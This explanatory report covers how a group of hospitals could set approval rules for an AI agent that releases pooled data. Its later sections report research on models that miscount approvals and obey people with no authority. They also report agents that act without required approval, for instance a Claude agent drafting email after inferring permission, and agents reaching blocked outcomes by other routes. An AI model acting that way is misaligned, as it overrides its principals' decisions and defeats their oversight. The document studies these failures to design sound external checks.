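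### When the same minority loses badly or often

A majority rule doesn't account for how much each side cares. Suppose a release would gain A, B and C $10,000 each and cost D and E $30,000 each. The release would pass by three votes to two and leave the group $30,000 worse off.

The same hospitals may also lose every time. The two tables assume that each hospital's view varies independently, so E is on the winning side of most decisions. But suppose A, B and C are city hospitals, D and E are rural, and the two groups disagree on every request. Under a majority rule, all 32 decisions go against D and E. A four-of-five rule would prevent this, but no request would ever pass, so whichever group wanted a release would lose.

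The hospitals can reduce both problems by giving the majority less to decide. The simplest way is to let each hospital veto the use of its own records and nobody else's. If D refuses, the agent removes D's records and sends the rest. This works less well if the company wants all five sets or none, because D's refusal then blocks the sale for everyone. It also fails for things that nobody can divide afterwards, such as a statistical model the agent has trained on the whole pool.

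The principals who gain could also compensate those who lose. In the example above, A, B and C gain $30,000 between them, which can't cover losses of $60,000, so the release shouldn't go ahead. If D and E would lose only $12,000 each, the other three could pay them $24,000 and still come out ahead. But if D sets the figure for its own loss, it can hold out for more, and if the majority sets it, D may get too little. An outside valuer whom all five chose in advance would probably be fairer, although it's hard to put a price on a patient's privacy.

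A hospital could also have the right to leave with its records. This protects D only if there is a delay between the vote and the transfer, because D can't take back records the company already has. The right also gives large members more influence than their single vote does. If E supplied 40% of the records, a threat to leave might work almost as well as a veto.

The hospitals can sometimes split the action. They might all agree to let the company run its analysis on their servers and receive only the totals, while they keep arguing about the full copy. But splitting can also be a way around the rule. If releases of 1% of the pool need only a majority, three hospitals could send the whole pool in a hundred parts. The software should therefore count everything a recipient has already received.

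### Partnerships

American partnership law requires a majority for some decisions and unanimity for others. According to the official comment in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Establish the Uniform Partnership Act*, a majority of partners may decide matters in the ordinary course of business, but changes to the partnership agreement and matters outside the ordinary course require the consent of all partners. These rules apply only when the partners haven't agreed on different ones. The older version of the act didn't mention extraordinary matters, but courts generally required unanimous consent for them.

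Florida's version, published by the Florida Senate, also requires every partner's consent to admit a new partner. In Texas, according to FindLaw's *Texas Business Organizations Code*, partners who hold a majority of the interests in the business decide ordinary matters. If hospital A held 55% of the interest, it could decide them alone.

Under the partnership rule, the agent could correct duplicate records with a majority's approval, but it would presumably need approval from all five hospitals to sell the whole pool. "Ordinary" is vague, though, and a sale may start to look ordinary if the consortium makes one every month. Courts can settle such questions afterwards, but an agent needs the answer before it acts, so the hospitals would have to list the ordinary actions and require unanimity for everything else.

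Under FindLaw's copy of Florida Statutes § 620.8301, a partner who acts without authority generally still binds the partnership if the act looks like ordinary business, unless the outsider knew or had received notice that the partner lacked authority. An act that doesn't look ordinary binds the partnership only if all the other partners authorized it or the written agreement allows it. These rules may free B to E from a contract that A signed alone, but they wouldn't retrieve the data.

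### Government bonds

When a government can't repay its debts, it usually asks bondholders to exchange their bonds for new ones worth less. Bonds issued under New York law traditionally let a government change the payment terms only if every holder agreed. Holders therefore had a reason to refuse, wait for others to accept a loss, and then demand full payment. In the Greek restructuring of 2012, holdouts with €6.4 billion of bonds received full repayment, while investors who took part lost around 60% of their bonds' value.

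Collective action clauses replace unanimity with a supermajority. In the classic version, holders of 75% of a bond can accept new terms for all its holders. New Rules for Global Finance's *Contractual Approach* reports that about 30% of emerging-market government bonds contained such clauses at the end of 2002, but close to 90% of new international bonds did by 2004. Euro-area governments have had to include them in new bonds since 2013.

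Fang, Schumacher and Trebesch (2020), in *Restructuring sovereign bonds*, examined 23 restructurings since 1994 that involved foreign creditors. More bondholders held out when they faced larger losses and when the bond was small or under foreign law. They conclude that collective action clauses reduce the risk of holdouts. However, Central Banking's *Sovereign debt needs strong collective action clauses* summarises their results as showing that clauses with a separate vote on each bond fail to prevent holdouts, and that only the strongest form is likely to work. The sample of 23 restructurings leaves some doubt about the size of the effect.

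A change is easier to block when the holders of each bond vote separately. At a 75% threshold, an investor can block a change to a $100 million bond by holding a little over $25 million of it. If holders of $10 billion in bonds vote together, blocking takes more than $2.5 billion. The International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a model clause in 2014 that allows such a combined vote. Under one option, the holders of 75% of the total can bind everyone, provided the government offers all of them the same terms. Another option requires two-thirds of the total and more than half of each bond.

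Requiring equal terms stops a large majority from giving itself a better deal than everyone else. This would protect the hospitals less than it protects bondholders, because identical terms can affect the hospitals differently. A bondholder loses money in proportion to her holding, but D's patients with a rare disease would be easier to identify than A's patients, even if all five hospitals signed the same licence for the same price.

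### How people give way over shared photos

Such and Criado (2015), in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, studied a smaller version of the problem. They designed software that proposes who may see a photo when the people in it disagree. It estimates each person's willingness to give way from two quantities. S is how sensitive the photo is to her, which the software infers from how close a friend must be before she would share it. I is how much the particular viewer matters to her. Both range from 0 to δ, the top of a scale of closeness between friends. Her willingness is

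W = ½ · ((δ − I)/(δ + I) + (δ − S)/(δ + S)).

In the paper's example, Bob wants Eve to see a photo and Alice doesn't. With δ = 5, I = 1 and S = 2, Alice's willingness to give way is ½ · (4/6 + 3/7), or about 0.55. The software classes anything above 0.5 as high, so it predicts that Alice will give way. Bob's willingness is low because Eve is his best friend, so Eve gets access.

If anyone strongly objects, the software denies access to the photo, even if others strongly want to share it. If someone objects only mildly and another person strongly wants to share, the software allows access. It uses a majority vote only when nobody minds much, and gives the uploader an extra vote in a tie. Anyone can reject the software's proposal, and the people in the photo then have to negotiate with each other.

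Fifty volunteers each imagined being in ten photos, for 500 cases in total. For each photo, they chose who could see it, learned that the others disagreed about one viewer, and said whether they would give way. The software predicted that they would in 283 cases, 172 because they didn't seem to mind much and 111 because someone else strongly objected. Its predictions matched their answers more often than any of three fixed rules did. The most accurate of these rules let any objector block access, the next used a majority vote, and the least accurate let the uploader decide.

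The volunteers were role-playing, so they lost nothing by being generous, and friends may be more willing to give way than hospitals with money at stake. If strong objections blocked a release, D could also get its way by labeling all its records highly sensitive. Such and Criado suggest blurring a person's face when the group can't agree, which protects that person and lets the others share the photo. The hospitals could similarly remove D's records from the copy.

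## When should one designated authority decide, and what breaks a deadlock?

Taking D's records out of the copy settles a dispute only if the hospitals agree on what to take out and every director answers. If the hospitals can't agree, or a director doesn't answer, they may want one person whose decision binds all five.

They could use such a person in three ways. A standing delegate decides a class of requests, so the hospitals never have to vote on them. An arbiter decides only after the hospitals have failed to. An emergency decider acts when waiting for the usual approvals would do more harm than a mistake. Each needs a written appointment that the executor can check before it accepts the person's signature. For the hospitals, it might record the following:

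| | Standing delegate | Arbiter | Emergency decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed her | All five hospitals | All five, before any dispute | All five, through a duty rota |
| Scope | Summary statistics for universities | Requests that the ordinary rule leaves undecided | Cutting off access, or sending records needed for urgent treatment |
| Expiry | 31 December | End of the pooling agreement | 24 hours after each use begins |
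| Conflicts of interest | Steps aside if her own hospital is a partner in the research | No ties to any hospital or requester | May not approve requests from her own department |

If the record contained only a name and a job title, the delegate for university requests could sign the company's licence, and the executor would have no basis for rejecting her signature. Authority over one decision also doesn't extend to related decisions, so a delegate who may choose between two recipients on a list can't add a third.

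### What one decider gains and risks

People often delegate to save time, but a single decider isn't always faster than a vote. Suppose each director takes 24 hours on average to answer, and her chance of answering in the next hour stays the same however long the request has waited. If the agent asks all five at once, the first answer arrives after 24/5 = 4.8 hours on average, the second 24/4 = 6 hours later, the third 24/3 = 8 hours after that, and so on. If everyone approves, the agent waits this long for permission:

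| Rule | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Majority of five | 18.8 hours |
| Designated authority | 24 hours |
| Four of five | 30.8 hours |
| All five | 54.8 hours |

A majority of five directors decides faster than one director with the same response habits, because it doesn't have to wait for the two slowest. A delegate is faster than a majority only if answering quickly is part of her job. Either way, she saves her colleagues time, since one person reviews the request instead of five.

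If she is a much better judge than the directors, letting her decide alone can produce the fewest errors. A delegate who decides alone also can't later claim she thought four colleagues were checking.

A signature makes the delegate accountable for her decision but doesn't ensure that the decision is sound. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a signed record that ties a decision about a halted agent to one identified person. It acknowledges that a malicious decision signed with a valid key will still pass verification. An optional extension requires signatures from k of n different people. The hospitals could let the delegate sign alone for small releases and require a second signature for larger ones.

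Relying on one person also creates a single point of failure. If the delegate is ill, nobody can approve anything, and the company has to win over only one person instead of three, for example by offering her a consulting job. If she doesn't answer within, say, four hours, a deputy can take over. To make her harder to influence, the hospitals can require her to declare her interests, keep her term short, and delay each release by a day so that any hospital can call for an ordinary vote, though the delay uses up some of the time saved by having one person decide.

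People may also mistake seniority for authority and let the most senior doctor at A decide about D's records. Language models don't rank users reliably either, so the executor should check who was appointed to decide and ignore job titles.

### Choosing the arbiter before the dispute

An arbiter costs nothing until the hospitals disagree, and she can then end a dispute that would otherwise drag on. But if the hospitals wait for a dispute before choosing her, each will want someone who shares its view.

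*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), an Internet-Draft on disputes over payments between agents, requires principals to choose a pool of arbiters in advance for all but the smallest class of transaction. When a principal deploys its agent, it signs an arbitration mandate that identifies the pool, the governing law, the fees, and what happens if the arbiters miss their deadline. The principal can replace the mandate later, but transactions already under way stay under the old one, so a party that expects to lose can't change arbiters partway through. Software then draws arbiters from the pool using a random function whose result neither side can choose and anyone can check.

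Drawing arbiters at random doesn't prevent bias if somebody has filled the pool with friends. In the first version of Stone's protocol, his own company, SwarmSync, selects the pool. The mandate's required fields don't include an expiry date or a declaration of conflicts of interest, although each arbiter's credentials expire.

*Contestability Bindings for Authorized Agent Actions* (Pinto, 2026), an Internet-Draft, defines a signed record of where somebody can contest an agent's action. Software uses the signatures to classify the choice of forum as unilateral, multiparty, external or indeterminate. If A alone picked the arbiter, the choice is unilateral, even if the arbiter signed a statement accepting the role. If all five hospitals signed, the choice can count as multiparty. The software never classifies a forum as independent, because signatures can't prove, for example, that the arbiter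 isn't a friend of A's director.

Pinto's record also includes whether filing an objection has no effect, puts the action on hold before the agent acts, or leads to a restriction afterwards. Patients, who aren't on the hospitals' roster, could object this way, but only a hold would protect them.

### How MPAC handles a dispute

MPAC, the protocol that Qian and colleagues designed for cases like Alice and Bob's, specifies who may decide at each stage of a dispute. It assumes that every principal has its own agent and that a program called the coordinator connects them.

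Before acting, an agent declares its goal, the resources it will touch, and how long the declaration lasts. The coordinator compares these declarations and reports a conflict if they overlap. Each side can then mark the conflict as seen, accepted or disputed.

What happens next depends on the mode the parties chose at the start. In pre-commit mode, an agent proposes an operation, the coordinator reviews and authorizes it, and the agent then carries it out and reports the result. In post-commit mode, the agent acts first and reports afterwards. Qian and colleagues recommend pre-commit mode for work across organisations.

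Before anyone escalates a conflict, an owner or a designated arbiter may resolve it. After escalation, only an arbiter or the person or agent it was escalated to may resolve it. The coordinator rejects a resolution from anyone else.

An agent cannot appoint itself arbiter. It may request the role when it joins, but the coordinator grants only roles that the session's policy allows. If there is no policy, every agent is an ordinary contributor. Qian and colleagues report that self-appointment was a common type of bug in early drafts and would have let an attacker approve its own resolutions. Their two implementations include 66 tests that try to get around this and other rules.

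If nobody resolves the conflict in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed resources and rejects any change to them. It checks which resources an operation targets, so an agent can't avoid the freeze by leaving out the reference to its declared intent. The freeze doesn't settle the dispute. A later three-phase sequence can force the conflict closed, but the paper doesn't describe the phases.

Suppose each of the five hospitals has its own agent. A's agent declares that it will send the pool to the company, and D's agent declares that it will keep D's records inside. The two declarations overlap, so the coordinator reports a conflict. If D's agent had declared nothing, the coordinator might have missed it. The freeze wouldn't stop A's agent from sending a copy either, because it blocks changes to shared resources and copying leaves the pool unchanged. To block it, the hospitals would have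 to define each release as a change to something shared, such as a register of releases.

Neither the paper nor the documentation for the Python package *mpac-protocol* on PyPI describes a voting rule. The coordinator checks that the sender of a resolution has the right role. If A and D are both owners, this check would apparently let A settle the conflict in its own favour. The hospitals would have to collect and count approvals separately, and make the coordinator wait for the result.

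The package's default settings would also be wrong for them. It starts in post-commit mode with no credentials required, so an agent would send the copy before announcing it. The default time limit for resolving a conflict is 300 seconds, which is too short for five directors. PyPI lists the protocol as experimental and not yet stable for production use.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinator is a single point of failure. If it goes down, agents must stop changing shared resources until it recovers. The design allows for crashes but assumes that the coordinator otherwise follows its rules, so if A ran it, the other four would have to trust A.

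Qian and colleagues also report a benchmark in which three agents running on the language model Claude reviewed the same code change. When the agents worked in parallel under MPAC instead of one after another with a human mediating, the total time fell from 132 to 27 seconds. Time spent waiting and redoing work fell from 69 to 3 seconds, while time spent on decisions fell only from 63 to 57 seconds.

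The paper stresses that each arrangement was run only once. Much of the gain could come from working in parallel, since 63 seconds of decisions split evenly among three agents is 21 seconds each. The benchmark measured coordination time and didn't test any approval rule. In a separate demonstration, a third Claude agent, prompted to act as a judge, settled a dispute between two owners. This shows that the messages work, but not that the judge decides well.

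### Lowering the threshold in an emergency

Suppose the agent detects someone copying the pool through a stolen account at two in the morning. The intruder would finish before four directors answered. A duty officer should be able to cut off outside access on her own, because the hospitals can restore it in the morning if she is wrong.

Sending data in an emergency is harder to justify. A poison centre might need ten patients' records to treat them tonight, and nobody could take the records back afterwards. *SARC*'s any-of rule would let one senior clinician approve the transfer. There is a strong case for such a rule when patients could die during a vote, but it also gives anyone whose request is moving slowly a reason to call it urgent. The hospitals should therefore list in advance what counts as an emergency, and the list shouldn't include a deadline that the company sets for its own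 offer.

Lowering a threshold from four approvals to one changes the rule, and the record should not present the result as an ordinary approval. It should contain:

- the usual rule and the lower one that replaced it;
- the reason there was no time for the usual rule;
- the time at which the lower threshold ends;
- any later vote on the decision, and any remedy for people it harmed.

For the poison centre, the decision record might show that one approval was enough instead of four because a patient was losing consciousness, that the lower threshold ended at six in the morning, and that all five directors would vote by Friday. If they approve, the centre may keep using the transferred records, but the vote doesn't mean that they had approved the first transfer. If they refuse, the centre has to delete the records, which is at best a partial remedy.

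All five hospitals should be told as soon as anyone uses the emergency power, and they should review how often people use it. If the duty officer uses it every week, the hospitals probably need a faster ordinary approval rule.

### What silence can mean

A director who doesn't answer may be ill, undecided, or hoping that the request goes away. The policy has to specify how to count her silence before the window closes. That rule can determine the result, as it does here when E doesn't answer.

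| E's silence means | "All" rule; A, B, C and D approve | Four-of-five rule; A, B and C approve, D refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Do not send (4 of 5) | Do not send (3 of 5) |
| Consent after notice | Send (5 of 5) | Send (4 of 5) |
| Escalation | Someone else decides | Someone else decides |
| A smaller roster | Send (4 of 4) | Do not send (3 of 4) |

In the last row, the four-of-five rule still requires 80% of the smaller roster, which means all four remaining hospitals.

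Treating silence as refusal suits irreversible actions, because the hospitals can still approve the release later. It is less suitable for actions that stop harm, such as ending a faulty weekly extract. It also means that delay helps whoever opposes the request. E can block the release without replying or giving a reason, and anyone else can block it by keeping the message from reaching E.

Under consent after notice, silence counts as approval. According to the CDS Determinations Committees' *brief in support of the no answer to the reviewable question* (2018), a loan agreement for the retailer Sears let lenders sell their share of the loan with the borrowers' consent. If the borrowers didn't answer within ten business days, they counted as consenting.

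*PACT*, a protocol for agents sharing one resource, likewise treats silence as acceptance, so that only disagreements need attention. In Stone's draft, a buyer accepts the work by staying silent through the dispute window, which lasts 72 hours or 14 days depending on the transaction.

This saves a lot of effort on routine actions that the hospitals can undo, such as correcting a duplicate record. But delay helps whoever wants the action. A company could send its request the day before a holiday, and someone with a right to object might hear of it too late to use that right. Pinto therefore starts the objection period at an authenticated event, such as proof of delivery, and doesn't let the sender shorten it by claiming to have given notice earlier. Even with proof of delivery, silence is weak evidence that E agrees to something irreversible.

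Escalation passes the decision to a higher authority. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the agent stops and resumes only when that authority responds. He and Yu's system also escalates undecided requests. Escalation suits irreversible actions, as long as the agent holds the action while it waits. Delay helps whichever side expects the higher authority to agree with it, so a hospital that is losing may prefer not to answer. The last authority in the chain also needs a deadline and a default, or the request could stay open forever.

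The default can also reward delay. One table in Stone's draft lists a refund to the buyer if the arbiters miss their deadline, which gives a buyer with a weak case a reason to slow them down. The draft's text instead recommends keeping the money on hold and assigning a new panel.

The hospitals could also drop silent members from the roster. Lenders call this "snooze you lose". According to 9fin, a news service for debt markets, older loan terms counted a silent lender as dissenting on changes that needed 100% approval. Many larger loans now exclude silent lenders from the count, even for decisions that require unanimity. Reorg (2023) reported that some European lenders had been "dragged" into later repayment dates they had never expressly agreed to.

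A smaller roster keeps a group working when members lose interest, but it favours members who answer quickly and anyone who sets a short deadline for replies. If only A answers the company's request, A's answer counts as a unanimous decision. The hospitals could accept this for reversible actions, with a minimum of, say, three approvals, but they shouldn't accept it for the copy, because E's records would leave without E's consent.

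Different actions can have different defaults. In Microsoft's access reviews, a reviewer decides whether people should keep their access to a system. Administrators can choose whether the software leaves the access unchanged, removes it, approves it, or follows its own recommendation if the reviewer doesn't respond. Removing access is often the safer choice, since a person who still needs it can ask for it back.

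### A deadlock over the company's request

Suppose the hospitals use a four-of-five rule with a three-day window, and the company's request arrives on Monday at 9:00. A, B and C approve. D refuses because a stranger could identify its rare-disease patients. E's director doesn't answer. By Thursday at 9:00, the request has three of the four approvals it needs and one of the two refusals that would block it, so E's answer would decide the matter.

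When the hospitals set up the pool, they agreed that an unanswered request goes to a deputy and then to an arbiter, and that the agent sends nothing in the meantime. Without these further steps, the request would fail. E's deputy has until Friday morning to respond. She replies that she has to step aside because her husband works for the company.

The request then goes to the arbiter. All five hospitals appointed her, her term is still running, and she has no ties to them or to the company. The agreement lets her supply only the missing answer, casting one vote in place of E. If she could decide the whole request, a director who wanted the sale but not the blame for it could stay silent and leave the decision to her.

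If she approves, the count reaches four and the copy goes out despite D's refusal. It will include E's records, although nobody at E has approved the licence. E accepted that risk when it signed the agreement. A hospital that finds the risk too great should insist from the start that its silence counts as refusal.

On Monday, the arbiter decides that D is right and refuses. The request now has two refusals, so it fails. She suggests a smaller file without D's rare-disease patients or any of E's records. The new file has a new action hash, so the old approvals don't count, and the agent asks all five hospitals again. A, B, C and D approve by Wednesday, and the agent sends the smaller file nine days after the first request.

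If the arbiter had not answered by Monday, the request would have gone to a second arbiter, and it would have failed if that arbiter had not answered within a day. The company might have withdrawn its offer in the meantime, and the hospitals would then have had to look for another buyer.

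## Can the AI agent itself be trusted to apply the rule?

Before the agent sent the smaller file, something had to confirm that A, B, C and D had approved it. The language model inside the agent could read the directors' messages and judge whether enough of them agreed. Alternatively, a program outside the model could check signed records, as EP-QUORUM's gate does, and block the transfer unless the records meet the rule.

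Suppose the directors discuss the request in a shared channel under the four-of-five rule. A and B write "approved". C writes "fine in principle, once our lawyers have looked at it". D writes nothing, but A's director says D agreed by phone. E adds a thumbs-up, which could refer to the request or to A's comment. At most three of these are approvals, but a model could easily count five. A program that counts only signatures would count none, so the agent would have to ask the directors to sign.

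### How well models follow fixed authority

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, a set of simulated workplace situations in which one assistant serves several people. It has three tasks.

In the first, users with different levels of authority give instructions, and the higher level wins if they conflict. A chief executive might tell the assistant to halt a project while an engineer asks it to continue. In 304 scenarios, the model only selects which requests to accept. Its score is

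F₁ = 2 × (valid requests accepted) / (all requests accepted + all valid requests).

If four requests are valid and the model accepts all four plus an invalid one, it scores 8/9, or 89%. A model can therefore score well and still allow an unauthorized action. In another 1,298 scenarios, the model has to carry out the instructions, and software checks what share of the requirements, such as a word limit, it meets.

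In the second task's 216 scenarios, the model guards restricted information, such as a salary database, and has a list of who may see it. Unauthorized people also try to get it, sometimes by claiming permission they don't have. The privacy score is the share of unauthorized people who get nothing, and the utility score is the share of authorized people who get what they asked for.

In the third task, also with 216 scenarios, the model has to find a meeting time that suits every required attendee. In half the scenarios, people reveal some of their constraints only when the model asks.

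These are the scores, in per cent, of the four models with the highest averages:

| Model | Selection | Execution | Privacy | Utility | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

Three of the four models score about 97 on selection. They do worse at acting on conflicting instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's execution accuracy falls from 94.2% when users' instructions agree to 86.8% when they conflict, while GLM-5.3's falls only from 94.2% to 91.2%.

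Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score falls from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth, so a company that the agent refuses at first might succeed by asking again. GPT-5.6 Sol leaks almost nothing but fails about two in five authorized requests, so an agent built on it might hold back a release that all five hospitals had approved.

Scheduling is the hardest task, and even GLM-5.3 fails one time in five. In a transcript from a much older model, Llama 3 70B, a required attendee replies that he has critical maintenance at the proposed time, but the model announces a consensus and books the meeting. In the hospital example, this would mean sending the copy after D had refused.

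Keeping track of separate people seems to cause much of the difficulty. Yang and colleagues reran the task on four older models with the same constraints, but with one organiser who answered from everyone's calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. A model that counts approvals also has to keep track of who said what.

Other language models played the users in the second and third tasks. Using a weaker model as the users lowered scheduling success by 3 to 28 points, so the scores are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a model would fail in a real hospital.

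Muses-Bench tests whether models follow the highest-ranking user, which resembles obeying a designated authority, and whether they can find a meeting time for every required attendee, which resembles getting unanimous approval. None of its tasks requires a model to apply a majority or k-of-n rule. The results give reason to doubt that a model would reliably count three of five approvals, but they don't measure how often it would fail.

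### Putting the rule in the prompt

Clearer instructions did not consistently improve accuracy in a test of four older models. The ordinary prompt in the first task already told models to put higher authority first. Yang and colleagues added a verified list of every user's identity, role and authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Execution accuracy on conflicting instructions rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3 30B and fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 gained 3.4 points and GPT-4o mini lost 4.0, but both of these changes could be due to chance.

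They also tried a filter outside the model that let through only requests from the highest-ranking users. GPT-4o mini improved from 49.5% to 64.8%. Qwen3 30B fell from 60.3% to 55.2%, which may be chance or may mean that the filter removed context the model needed. The filter controlled only what the model read and didn't check approvals or block actions, so these results are little evidence of how well a gate like EP-QUORUM's would work.

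Job titles can also mislead a model. In another test, the most junior title usually carried the highest authority, and the prompt explained that authority followed ownership of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, while the accuracy of three other models barely changed. If the hospitals made a junior data manager their delegate, some models might still defer to a director who had no authority over the decision.

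### Who may cancel a promise

When people change their approvals, a model has to determine whose latest message counts. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulated team chat in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*. A team member asks a shared agent to do something later, such as booking a room once the agenda is final, and the agent promises to do it. Somebody then cancels the request before the agent has acted. Only the requester, or someone authorized by the requester or by company policy, may release the agent from its promise, so a manager can't do so on the basis of rank alone.

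The study had 15 conditions, which varied who cancelled (the person owed the promise, a named delegate, a colleague, a manager or a bot) and how. Some cancelled directly, some hinted, and some reported that the person owed the promise no longer wanted it. In one condition, the person owed the promise cancelled and a colleague then told the agent to go ahead after all. Each condition ran with and without a written policy on who may cancel, with a short and a long delay, and with eight kinds of task in three wordings, for a total of 1,440 episodes. The results come from the 1,080 episodes that Wei and colleagues had not used for tuning.

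They tested six models and distinguished two errors. An override means carrying out a promise after a valid cancellation. An unauthorized release means dropping a promise because someone with no right to cancel it said so, without asking the person it was owed to. The table gives results for four of the models, first without the written policy and then with it.

| Model | Override | Unauthorized release | Obeyed a colleague's "go ahead after all" | Handled correctly overall |
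|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% → 62% | 18% → 13% | 94% → 89% | 32% → 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% → 8% | 64% → 21% | 72% → 11% | 35% → 63% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% → 49% | 58% → 24% | 72% → 44% | 29% → 49% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% → 0% | 28% → 1% | 8% → 0% | 50% → 81% |

Some of the unauthorized releases may be due to forgetting, since gpt-6-luna without the policy also dropped 36% of the promises that nobody had cancelled. But when a colleague cancelled a promise directly, Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%.

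The small model, Qwen3.5-9B, acknowledges a valid cancellation and then carries out the task a few turns later. Wei and colleagues conclude that it loses track of the promise's status, whereas the larger models follow the conversation but defer to whoever spoke directly. A written rule helps with deference but can't restore information the model has lost. For gpt-6-luna, overrides even became more common with the policy.

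For the hospitals, an override is the worse error, because the agent could send the copy after D had withdrawn its approval. The "go ahead" condition is just as serious, because A's director might tell the agent to proceed after D withdraws.

With the written policy, gpt-6.1-sol made neither of these two dangerous errors. It also asked the person concerned every time somebody reported a cancellation second-hand, up from 44% without the policy, when it checked 89% of a colleague's reports and none of a manager's. But the "go ahead" condition had only 36 runs with the policy, so even if those runs were independent, the true error rate could be as high as about 8%. The chat was also scripted, and nobody in it was trying to deceive the agent.

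Wei and colleagues then had each of the other five models keep a ledger of promises, which it saw after every message. With the ledger but not the written policy, gpt-6-luna stopped overriding valid cancellations, but in 42% of the relevant runs it recorded a cancellation from someone with no right to make one. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 85%. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna recorded no invalid cancellations and handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

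The hospitals would face the same risk if the model kept the list of approvals, because it might record D's approval when only A has said that D approved. With signed approvals, nobody can create D's entry without D's key.

### How commercial agents enforce permissions

People who use a commercial agent often can't tell whether a model or ordinary code enforces the permissions they set. Michael and Roesner tried to find out for five products in May and June 2026. They set up new accounts, gave the agents access to an email account or a folder, and asked them to do tasks under each available setting. The products are closed, so the researchers had to infer the enforcement method from what each agent did.

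| Agent | Apparent enforcement of the user's permissions |
|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | A mixture of ordinary code, a model's judgement and questions to the user |
| Claude Cowork | Questions to the user, and in part only the agent's own compliance |
| Codex | Questions to the user, with an optional model reviewer that is off by default |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Questions to the user |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | None: users could set no permissions for its remote browser |

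With its "Needs approval" setting on, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the operation as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An email draft is harmless, but if the hospitals' agent treated "please prepare the company's copy" as approval to send it, the directors would never see an approval request.

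Michael and Roesner also found no way within the app to revoke a Claude Cowork session's access to a folder, and an old session still had access when they reopened it. In the hospital example, the agent could still use D's approval in an earlier session after D withdrew it.

Twelve of the 21 research proposals in the same survey use ordinary code or ask the user at this stage, rather than relying on a model's judgement. None of the 21 has a mathematical proof that its enforcement works as intended. Only one considers malicious users of a shared agent, so most were designed for a simpler case than the hospitals'.

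### How many participants an action really needs

A setting that requires approval has little effect if the agent can get the same result another way. For each outcome, such as deleting a file or reading a password, *AuthorityLens* looks for the smallest group of participants who can bring it about by any route. It covers 599 outcomes in 13 configurations of the coding agents Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI.

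In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, 597 of the outcomes are possible. The agent can achieve 318 of them alone and needs the user for the other 279, an average of 1.47 participants per outcome. "Full Access" differs mainly in that the agent no longer needs the user. It adds only two outcomes, but the agent can achieve all 599 alone.

OpenCode's "Plan" mode stops the main agent from editing ordinary files with its editing tool, but the agent can still change those files by running commands. It can achieve the same 537 outcomes as in the normal "Build" mode, all without involving the user. Gemini CLI's "Plan" mode also removes the command line, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

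The hospitals could apply the same test to the outcome "the company has a copy of the pool". The export tool may require four directors' signatures, but if the agent can also email the file, the smallest sufficient group is the agent alone. The agent can then bypass the four-of-five rule, however well the export tool enforces it.

Adding more agents doesn't necessarily add a check. When the main agent in Codex starts another agent, the new one has the same permissions. Five such agents with access to the pool could each send it without the others' agreement.

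*AuthorityLens* counts a model that reviews actions as a participant, just like a person. Codex's "Approve for me" mode therefore has the same average of 1.47 as "Ask for approval", even though a model reviews actions instead of the user. The measure also doesn't reflect how carefully anyone reviews actions. Since people accept most of the permission prompts they see, requiring a user's approval may add little protection. If the researchers missed a route, an outcome may need fewer participants than they report.

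### What an outside program can and can't check

The hospitals shouldn't let a model count the votes, because even a small error rate can produce a false approval. Suppose the model misreads each director's position 3% of the time, independently. If three hospitals have approved, two haven't, and the rule requires four approvals, the model will wrongly find at least four about 5.4% of the time. If the company can reword its request ten times and each attempt carries the same independent risk, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 43%. A program that checks signatures would count three approvals every time, however the company worded its request.

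The program may still have bugs, but the hospitals can read its code, test it on unusual cases and have an outsider inspect it. They can't do this nearly as well with a model, whose answer may depend on the wording of a message or the length of the conversation.

But the program can only check an action that arrives in a form it recognises. A release with a file, a recipient and a licence is easy to recognise. If the company instead asks the agent a hundred questions about D's rare-disease patients, it may learn their identities from the replies without requesting a file. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, found that checking each message separately can miss a protected record that several messages reveal together. The hospitals could require every outgoing message to pass through the gate, but then someone would have to define which answers count as a release.

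The model usually fills in the form too. If it labels the company's copy "summary statistics for a university", the program may apply the rule for such statistics, which requires only one delegate's approval. Her signature would be valid, so the file would go out. Where possible, the program should determine the type of action from facts it can check itself, such as the columns in the file and the recipient's address. If it can't classify a request, it should apply the strictest rule.

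A program that looks up a roster also cannot check whether the roster is right. If the pool began to include genetic tests, which can reveal facts about patients' relatives, the program would still ask only the same five hospitals, because the roster lists no one else. A language model might notice the problem, but models are also unreliable at recognising when a request needs someone else's authority.

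The hospitals can use both the model and the outside program if the model may stop an action but never permit one. The model would draft the request, explain the licence, remind E to answer and point out that the relatives may have an interest. If A's director reported that D had agreed by phone, the model would ask D to sign. The outside program would check the signatures and control the only credentials that allow the file to be sent.

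A model that can stop actions may also stop ones that have been approved. If it blocked two in five approved releases, as it might judging by GPT-5.6 Sol's utility score, the directors would soon ignore its holds or switch it off. So a named officer should be able to lift a hold and record the reason, but she shouldn't be able to supply a missing approval.
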